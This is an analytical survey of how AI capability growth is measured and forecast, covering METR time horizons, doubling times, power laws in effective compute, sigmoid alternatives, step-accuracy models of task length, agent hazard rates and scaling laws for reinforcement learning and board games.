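By May, METR's tasks were too easy to measure the best models reliably. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do, though it judged the advance roughly on trend.

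METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. In January, Cotra, now at METR, forecast that the best 50% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 24 hours, with only a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

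The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies a similar method to models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, using a separate set of machine-learning problems.

| Source | Models released | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| METR, January 2026 | from 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
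| METR's November update, via Faisal | recent models | about 3.6 months | 10 times |
| *WeirdML Time Horizons* | 2023 to 2026 | 4.8 months | 5.7 times |

The horizon has clearly grown faster since 2023 than before. The 89-day figure is based on few models and is probably too fast for 2026 as a whole. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* forecast that growth, then about 10 times a year, would slow in 2026 or 2027, but the November figure is still 10 times a year.

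### How much the task set can support

Doubling times are more reliable than the time horizons. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, although it is often an average of about four attempts or an expert's guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included this uncertainty in the calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a consistent error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time.

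*WeirdML Time Horizons* shows the same pattern. Its doubling time is close to METR's, but it estimates a time horizon of 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, three times METR's figure, and 24 minutes for GPT-4, seven times METR's.

The January task set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them. METR (2026) noted in March that no task was longer than 30 hours. METR also found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35 percent and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100 percent. The standard curve is too shallow because it has to fit occasional failures on very easy tasks.

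Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether equal ratios of human time are equal steps in difficulty. They refitted METR's data for 26 models, replacing log₂ t in the formula with a flexible curve f(log₂ t) that all the models share. Between 2 and 30 minutes, f is almost flat, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one. Outside that range, f is close to a straight line. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's. They don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially, but some of the early doublings represent little progress. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI capability has units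 of equal size.

METR's standard tasks are also tidier than most work. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, and the people who set the times had little prior knowledge of the project, like new employees. AI models do worse when tasks are messier or when a person judges the whole result. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update tested this with tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

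The gap between METR's time horizons and performance on real research work may be very large inside AI companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used ECI scores to estimate that the best models on 1 September 2026 had a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability. He calculates that this is 133 times the horizon in OpenAI's data on its own research work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the horizon in Google's (about 9 minutes). When he compares the same models on both measures, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. These ratios compare different kinds of tasks, and the 26.7 hours is converted from another scale. But the usual measurement errors can't explain even a factor of 33, which is a strong reason not to read METR's horizons as the length of ordinary research tasks that AI can take over.

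### Horizon as a power law of effective compute

METR plots horizons against release dates, which doesn't show how much of the growth comes from compute. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* plots them against training compute. Ten times the compute was associated with 5 times the horizon, or 3.2 times in a fit to four GPT models alone. But newer models also had better algorithms, and the plot can't separate their effect from that of compute.

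Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, try to separate them with a model. They assume that the horizon H depends only on effective compute, which is training compute F multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

H = f(A·F)

They make no assumption about the shape of f. If ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute, then

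growth of H = ε × (growth of F + growth of A)

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm. They also assume that only experiment compute drives better algorithms, so that A's growth rate settles at a fixed multiple r of the growth rate of experiment compute. If training and experiment compute both grow at a rate g, this gives

growth of H = ε × (1 + r) × g

From 2019 to 2025, both the horizon and compute grew at roughly constant rates. Since r is fixed, ε must have been constant too. Only a power law has a constant elasticity, so H ∝ (A·F)^ε. Halving the growth rate of compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the horizon.

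The argument doesn't account for AI systems speeding up research through their own labour, because labour isn't an input. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers in an appendix, halving the growth of compute lowers the growth of the horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50. The larger weakness is that constant growth rates over a few years are indirect evidence for a power law, since faster improvement in algorithms could have offset a falling ε.

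A direct test has to hold the algorithms fixed. Whitfill and colleagues used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because the models within each family differ in compute but share a training recipe. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. If horizons follow a power law in compute, each combination of family and benchmark should form a straight line on log-log axes, and the lines should be parallel. A single slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation within these combinations, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

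However, the lines flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained all sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the small models used their compute inefficiently. By the corrected Chinchilla constants, the 8-billion-parameter model took between five and six times the compute needed to reach the same loss with a good split between parameters and training data, while the 405-billion-parameter model was close to the optimum. Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach its loss under Hoffmann's formula, which raised R² to 0.949.

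Some flattening remained. A curve whose elasticity can change with compute fits even better, with an R² of 0.972, and its elasticity falls as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues have 30 data points from two model families, and they call this evidence consistent with a power law but not decisive.

They estimate the elasticity at 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that growth alone would double the horizon in a little over 11 months. The faster growth METR has measured has to come from better algorithms and post-training.

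### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues applied their proportional rule to OpenAI's forecast of its spending on compute up to 2030. In this forecast, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. They assumed that the slower rate would continue after 2030.

With the slowdown, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than on the simple trend. The delay is longer for harder milestones because models reach the easier ones before the slowdown begins. Delays also grow if the elasticity falls as compute increases. A one-week horizon at 50% reliability comes two years late under the power law and seven years late under the flattening curve.

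GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2.3 hours in August 2025 by METR's original estimate and 3.6 hours by the revised one. If the horizon doubled every 196 days from then on, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, in October 2027 by the original estimate or June 2027 by the revised one. So far, the horizon has been above both projections.

If the November 2026 figures are right, models had reached it by that month, about 7 months before the earlier date and 11 months before the later one. The comparison is rough because the newer figure comes from a different task set and a second-hand account.

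The slowdown in compute has not begun either, at least for training runs, whose compute Epoch AI still finds growing fivefold a year, so the projected delays remain untested. But the premise that the horizon grows at a constant rate has failed. The horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, about 1.8 times as fast as under the old trend. If compute is still growing at its old rate, then either ε × (1 + r) must have risen by a similar factor, or something outside the model, such as reinforcement learning or AI's own contribution to research, has added to the growth. A slowdown in compute could still delay progress, but the projection assumes a constant factor for converting compute growth into horizon growth, and that factor can change within a few years.

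### From the index to the time horizon

Ho and colleagues also fitted a link between the two scales:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

C is capability on the 2025 paper's original scale, where GPT-5 scores 2.65. The formula gives absurd results if C is a published ECI score such as 166. It had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for predictions from single benchmarks. The table compares the formula's results with METR's two sets of estimates, in minutes.

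| Model | C | Horizon from the formula | METR, original tasks | METR, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 138 | 214 |

The paper gives two doubling times for the horizon, about 5 months in the text and about 4 in a footnote, and the footnote is correct. A gain of 0.55 a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 7.6 each year, so the horizon doubles every 12 × ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) ≈ 4.1 months. The confidence interval for the annual gain gives a range of 3.4 to 5.0 months. With the separate rates before and after April 2024, the doubling time falls from 6.4 months to 3.3, much like the change in METR's own trend.

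The link also explains how a log-linear relation and a power law can describe the same progress. Substituting C = k·ln F + b gives

horizon = e^(3.69·b − 4.58) × F^(3.69·k)

This is a power law in compute with an elasticity of 3.69·k. The average k of 0.168 gives an elasticity of 0.62, and the Llama 3.1 value of 0.12 gives 0.44, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454. The agreement is partly expected, since both estimates use Llama 3.1 and benchmark scores. The older Llama families give 0.66 to 0.74. Across the full range of 0.44 to 0.74, ten times the compute could multiply the horizon by 2.8 to 5.5.

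### The sigmoid hypothesis

The early part of a sigmoid, or S-curve, looks exponential, so the growth in horizons could be the start of one. Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that a sigmoid fits METR's data about as well as an exponential. They fitted a sigmoid to the horizons of 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from November 2025. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, was 6 June 2025. The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

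That comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon. Measured in minutes, a 20 percent error on a 170-minute horizon counts more than a thousand times as much as a 20 percent error on a 5-minute one, so the latest few models largely determine the curve. The sigmoid also has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a forecast.

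Their curve nevertheless implies a ceiling of between three and four hours. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, in this case around June 2025, when the best models in METR's original data had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 exceeded that ceiling with an estimate of 4.8 hours on the original tasks, though with a very wide confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.6, even the lower end of the interval, 5.3 hours, is above the ceiling.

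Ge and colleagues' second model is harder to rule out. It treats the horizon as a product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

H = γ₁·B·(1 + γ₂·R)

Base capability (B) and reasoning (R) are both sigmoid functions of calendar time, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. In the fitted model, base capability passed its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own on 6 June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

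Once both sigmoids are past their inflection points, each factor can at most double, so their product can at most quadruple. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at the old seven-month doubling time gives about 6 hours for June 2026, which puts the sigmoid model's ceiling at about 24 hours at most. Tasks that take a working week are well above that ceiling, and the reported doubling time of 3.6 months gives no sign that growth is levelling off. Although the November results come from new tasks, they are strong evidence against a plateau in mid-2026.

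Progress may still consist of successive S-curves. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing rapidly until the last one passes its inflection point. On this view, growth continues only while new breakthroughs arrive. Someone can always add another sigmoid after the fact, so the idea is testable only if the number of curves is fixed in advance. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve: small changes in the early data lead to wildly different estimates of the ceiling.

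Ge and colleagues' sigmoids are also functions of time rather than compute. If compute growth slowed after 2028, the horizon would fall below its exponential trend even if it still followed exactly the same power law in effective compute.

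## Whether returns diminish depends on the unit

Whether extra training compute has diminishing returns depends on whether capability is measured by loss, the ECI or the time horizon, even for the same models. The table covers hypothetical models that share GPT-4's training methods and differ only in compute. The loss is calculated from the corrected Chinchilla constants. The ECI is on the 2025 scale and rises at the average slope Ho and colleagues found in the Llama families. Their formula converts the ECI to a time horizon.

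| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Index | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10^25 | 1.900 | 1.60 | 4 minutes |
| 2.1 × 10^26 | 1.872 | 1.99 | 16 minutes |
| 2.1 × 10^27 | 1.853 | 2.37 | 65 minutes |
| 2.1 × 10^28 | 1.841 | 2.76 | 4.5 hours |

Each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, but it adds the same 0.39 to the index and multiplies the time horizon by 4.2. The gain in time horizon therefore grows from 12 minutes to 50 and then to more than 200.

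The index grows with the logarithm of compute, and the horizon follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 0.62. The horizon looks exponential when plotted against the number of tenfold increases in compute, or against time if compute grows by a constant factor each year. It still grows more slowly than compute, since doubling the horizon takes about three times the compute.

A scale with better returns is easy to invent. If you rate each model by the compute that GPT-4's methods would need to match it, capability is proportional to compute by definition. Raising 2 to the power of that rating makes returns exponential. All these scales rank the models in the same order.

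### Is intelligence the logarithm of resources?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" that go into training and running it. By resources he mainly means training compute, data and the compute that the finished model uses. The logarithmic relationship fits the index column well for training compute.

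The strongest reply is that the logarithm comes partly from how the index is built. Suppose a test score is a sigmoid in the logarithm of training compute F, with steepness k and midpoint m. The index assumes that the score is also a sigmoid in capability C, with slope α and difficulty D. If both are true, then

α·(C − D) = k·(log₁₀ F − m)

and C has to be a linear function of log F. Lewis points out that the assumed curve sets the size of every interval on the index, and that other curves can fit benchmark data just as well.

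One could also measure capability by the odds of a right answer, score/(1 − score). On WinoGrande, where the index has a slope of 1 by convention, the odds are e^C. With the average Llama slope, the odds follow a power law, F^0.168, so ten times the compute raises them by 47 percent. Unlike the index, this scale has a true zero.

Lewis notes that if each benchmark could have a curve of its own shape, the scores would determine only the order of the models. A benchmark index therefore combines an order with a convention about distances, and neither is a natural quantity of intelligence. He found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and the models' ranks, so a chart of ranks would look much like a chart of ECI scores. But ranks don't measure amounts of intelligence, because a company could add a hundred ranks by releasing a hundred tiny upgrades.

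The logarithm is still convenient because compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, and on a scale proportional to compute nearly every older model would be close to zero. Altman's third observation is that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential", so he doesn't conclude that returns are poor. Even if value V were only exponential in intelligence I, V = e^(cI) with I = ln R would give V = R^c, which grows faster than the resources R whenever c is above 1. His case for ever-larger investment depends on this observation, but he offers no measurements to support it.

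The choice of scale also affects claims that progress is accelerating. On a linear axis, a horizon with a constant doubling time appears to accelerate forever. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore uses the logarithm of the horizon. Reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models on this measure, on the ECI and on an index of mathematics tests. A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

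An abrupt change of pace is more robust to a change of scale than a gradual bend is, because a smooth change of scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. Lewis still doubts that the ECI and the horizon confirm each other, because designers choose tests that distinguish between current models, which could have distorted both scales in the same way.

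### The case that scaling is inefficient

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay released by Forethought, Oxford researcher Toby Ord draws a pessimistic conclusion from the scaling laws. He defines accuracy as 1 divided by the loss. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.050, accuracy grows as the 20th root of compute, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy. Halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the compute it required grew this fast. Ord adds that better algorithms reduce the compute required by a constant factor each year but do not change the exponent.

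Part of the steepness arises because Ord measures total loss, which includes a floor that more compute can't lower. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving only the excess loss above that floor takes 49 times the compute. Compute then grows as roughly the 6th power of the factor by which loss falls, instead of the 20th, which is still steep.

Ord himself makes a stronger reply, that real-world benefits may scale much better than technical measures of quality. If revenue rises faster than costs, companies have good reason to keep investing, no matter how slowly the loss falls. He suggests this could explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

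One part of Ord's argument doesn't depend on the unit used to measure improvement. GPT-3 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-2, GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute of GPT-3, and no input can keep multiplying like that indefinitely. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord estimated that the boost from scaling compute would fall by about half, with an appreciable slowdown in 2027 or later, so fast progress during 2026 is not yet evidence against that estimate.

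### From step accuracy to task length

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe how small gains on one scale can become large gains on another. They start from the same rule as for multi-step tests: if errors are independent and any error ruins the task, a model with step accuracy p completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this to 0.5 gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

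H = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy on each step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 80% | 3 |
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

When accuracy p is close to 1, task length H is about 0.69/(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the task length. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while accuracy improves by less and less. Raising accuracy from 50 to 71 percent doubles H, and so does each further increase to 84, 92 and 96 percent.

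If the error per step falls as F^(−c), the formula implies that the time horizon H grows as F^c. With c equal to the corrected Chinchilla exponent of 0.178, ten times the compute would multiply the horizon by only 1.5, compared with the 2.8 to 5.5 estimated from benchmark data. Either errors on task steps fall much faster than the excess loss, or the formula leaves out something important.

Sinha and colleagues used the two assumptions only for illustration, and their experiments contradict the first. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then gave them one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfectly accurate on the first turn. Yet the accuracy of even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without written reasoning, fell below 50 percent within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would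 not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

To find out why, the researchers replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more answers they replaced, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when the models were very large. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not lose accuracy in this way, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning models also completed far more steps in a single answer. GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, each with at least 80 percent success. The formula gives step accuracies of 99.99 and 99.95 percent, so a difference too small to notice on a short test accounts for a fivefold difference in length. Real tasks are less uniform, and they often let a model go back and fix a mistake.

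### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Ord applied the same idea to METR's data, with human working time in place of steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

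T₅₀ is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-hour task. The 80% horizon is about a third of T₅₀, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured horizons of 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%. The ratio is about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted third given the noise.

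People did not fit the pattern. Their success rate fell to about 50 percent at 1.5 hours. A constant failure rate would imply 0.4 percent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20 percent. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25 percent, an arithmetic slip that understates the gap.) People may be better at repairing mistakes, or the average may mix people of different ability.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts a newer fit with one more parameter, κ:

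S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^κ)

The failure rate is constant when κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on when κ is lower. Estimates of κ are about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With κ = 0.6, an agent completes a task twice as long as its 50% horizon 35 percent of the time, rather than 25 percent under a constant rate, but it is less reliable on short tasks. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 99% horizon is about 10 minutes under a constant rate but only 37 seconds with κ = 0.6. METR's curve fits slightly better than the κ = 0.6 curve and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, so Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain.

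Either recovery from errors or a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce a falling failure rate. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 15 minutes and the other half 4 hours. The average success rate is 45 percent on one-hour tasks and 36 percent on two-hour tasks, whereas a single constant failure rate would give 20 percent (45 percent squared) on the latter. The failure rate is constant within every task, but the easy half accounts for more of the successes as tasks get longer.

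Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proves that this ambiguity is general. A fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that the true value within tasks is at least 0.6, so the failure rate could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. In METR's data, the runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if runs were independent, which suggests that tasks differ greatly in difficulty.

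Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in a short task and a long one. He gave the open model Qwen3-8B chains of 24 or 48 simple calculations, with the same first 24 in both. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The step formula gives a 50% horizon of 121 steps from the first result and 50 from the second. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the drop in accuracy. A second open model, tested on chains of 48 and 96 steps, showed an even larger drop.

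Sinha's central point still holds after these tests, because a small cut in a low error rate can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model completes. But the formula is unreliable for converting short-task accuracy into a time horizon. It overestimates the horizon if steps get harder in longer tasks, and underestimates it if models correct their errors.

### What would make a unit less arbitrary?

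A human reference range makes scores easy to interpret, but it doesn't make the intervals equal. Lewis notes that if capability were proportional to the time horizon, the increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6 would exceed all earlier progress combined. The range also has an upper limit. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) observes that an artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon without being arbitrarily capable, since it could do human tasks of any length. The horizon therefore reaches infinity at a finite level of ability, which a constant doubling time can't produce. Similarly, the best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of beating people no longer measure how much better they are.

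Money has a true zero, so ratios between amounts are meaningful. Friar (2026) reports in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion and then more than $20 billion. If the relationship is a power law, revenue rises with capacity to the power of about 1.02, so returns increase very slightly instead of diminishing.

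Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that more compute would have brought faster growth. Ord doubts that the compute caused the revenue, and thinks revenue more likely determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. Capacity in gigawatts also includes more than training compute, since serving more customers takes more capacity even if the models stay the same.

Revenue is also a poor measure of capability because AI prices fall quickly. Altman's second observation is that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, so the same ability earns far less per use a year later. The value of a task also doesn't rise in fixed proportion to its length. In the discussion with Ord, Ben West notes that a constant hourly wage would make a task twice as long worth exactly twice as much, which he considers an implausible simplification.

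Research output is the most relevant unit for judging whether AI speeds up its own development. It has a true zero, and its ratios have a practical meaning because a team with twice the output finishes the same programme in half the time. It can also grow very differently from a test score. Lewis contrasts an autopilot, which may be useless until it almost never fails, with a system for scientific discovery, which could be transformative even if it rarely succeeds. Research output is difficult to measure, but using it avoids the need for a natural scale of intelligence, because the unit of capability cancels out of the condition for self-sustaining acceleration.

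## Reinforcement learning and compute spent at the time of use

The scaling laws for loss describe pre-training, but recent models owe much of their ability to the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL) after pre-training and to the extra compute used on each answer when people run the model.

### Training by trial and reward

In RL, the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result and returns a reward, and the training algorithm makes rewarded attempts more likely. Pre-training uses a fixed body of text and gets an error signal from every token. In RL, the model generates its own training data, which change as it improves, and a long attempt may produce only one right-or-wrong signal. Researchers track the success rate instead of the loss, and this rate cannot exceed 100%.

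The usual algorithms compare several attempts at the same problem, so a problem is useful only if some attempts succeed and others fail. With 16 independent attempts, this happens only 15 percent of the time if the model's success rate on the problem is 1 percent or 99 percent, but almost always if it is 50 percent. This is one reason to expect progress to be slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again as the success rate approaches 100 percent.

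### A sigmoid for reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed such a curve for a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches.
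- C_mid is the midpoint, the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- B is the efficiency term. A larger B gives a steeper climb.

This is the same sigmoid in log compute that describes many benchmark scores. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test it (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 100,000 GPU-hours. They regularly measured its success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the rest, with a ceiling of 0.645. Three repeats of a shorter run suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling. A larger mixture-of-experts model also stayed close to the curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours as training continued to 45,000.

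A power law fitted to the same half of the long run did much worse. It predicted a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered that prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid's prediction stayed at 0.645.

The ceiling depends on the training method. In one early experiment, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it but slowed early progress, so a method that looks worse in a short run can do better in a long one. The larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth as much RL compute.

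These forecasts cover a two- to threefold increase in compute and depend on training remaining stable. Khatri and colleagues' original method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve provides little evidence of how well the skill transfers.

### Sigmoid or straight line?

Several groups now use a simpler, log-linear law for RL. The table compares the sigmoid with the straight line tangent to it at the midpoint, using B = 1.70 from the long run. The entries are percentages of the total possible gain.

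| RL compute, relative to the midpoint | Sigmoid | Log-linear |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 24% | 21% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 79% |
| 4 | 91% | 109% |
| 10 | 98% | 148% |

Within a factor of two of the midpoint, the line and the sigmoid would be hard to tell apart in noisy data. At four times the midpoint, the line is above the ceiling. The sigmoid makes nearly all of its gain, from 2 to 98 percent, within a hundredfold range of compute, which is very narrow by the standards of pre-training.

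In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the two laws on a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point it had used almost twice the compute. Both laws fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a version trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while a version trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the sigmoid predicted. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but much less so for coding and planning. They also prove, for a simplified model of RL, that both laws are good approximations over a short range. A close fit to a short run is therefore weak evidence for either law's long-range forecast.

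### How pre-training changes the returns to RL

Both laws take the pre-trained model as given. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the two stages together. They pre-trained small models on human chess games, taught them to write out possible lines of play, and then used RL on chess puzzles. Their joint law for the share of puzzles solved on the first attempt is

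R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log₁₀(C_RL / C_ref)

where L is the pre-training loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pre-training tokens, C_RL the RL compute and C_ref a reference amount, 10^20 FLOP. The function f gives the score at the reference amount, and g gives the gain from each tenfold rise in RL compute.

Models with lower pre-training loss scored higher after RL, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 at the reference amount of RL. More pre-training raised the whole RL curve and made it steeper, so models that had seen more text gained more from each tenfold increase in RL.

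Shen and colleagues combined this law with a Chinchilla-style formula for the loss to find the best way to divide a budget between pre-training and RL. The best share for RL grew with the budget, from about 20 percent when the best model size was 50 million parameters to 28 percent when it was 680 million. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same two effects of pre-training. However, the largest budget in the calculation was 10^21 FLOP, about 500,000 times less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The slopes also shrank on easy puzzles as scores approached the maximum.

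Developers must also divide RL compute between trying more problems and making more attempts at each one. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) reports that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off, at a value that depends on the model, the number of problems and their difficulty. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, using anywhere from 8 to 32 attempts per problem gave nearly the same curve when the total number of attempts per step was fixed.

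### Playing strength in games

The first scaling laws for RL came from board games. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 models to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. He used AlphaZero, a method where a network learns by playing against itself, aided by a search through possible moves. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and training all the models took only about 500 GPU-hours.

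Jones rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. As compute increased, the best achievable rating stayed at the level of random play, then rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase, then leveled off at perfect play. The slope was the same on every board, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Results from small boards accurately predicted those from larger ones.

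Since Elo is a logarithm of the odds, this log-linear relation is also a power law. If a tenfold rise in compute C adds s points, the odds of winning grow as C^(s/400), which is C^1.25 for Hex. A player with twice its opponent's compute then wins about 70 percent of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* describes similar power laws in Connect Four and Pentago.

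Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind extended this approach to single-player games in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They had each pair of agents play the same levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Ratings rose by 241 points per tenfold increase in compute in Starpilot, a shooting game, and by 224 in Craftax, a game of exploration and combat. The odds of winning therefore grew as roughly C^0.6, about half the Hex exponent. When they extrapolated to 100 times the compute used in the fit, both agents' ratings were about 80 points below the forecast, an error of 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. Raw game scores were much harder to predict than ratings.

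In Zheng and colleagues' Craftax results, a larger model was ahead of a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, behind at 3 × 10^14 and ahead again at 10^15. They think the agents were giving up the skill of fighting enemies as they learned the more rewarding skill of entering a dungeon. Replacing a skill takes less capacity than adding one, so the smaller model could benefit from seeing more of the game for the same compute. They doubt that any single law covers all RL environments, because the curve depends on how rewards and learning interact.

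### Exchanging training compute for compute per answer

Jones also varied how much his trained models searched before each move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a model could reach the same rating with about 15 times less search. This trade-off held until the search was down to a single position.

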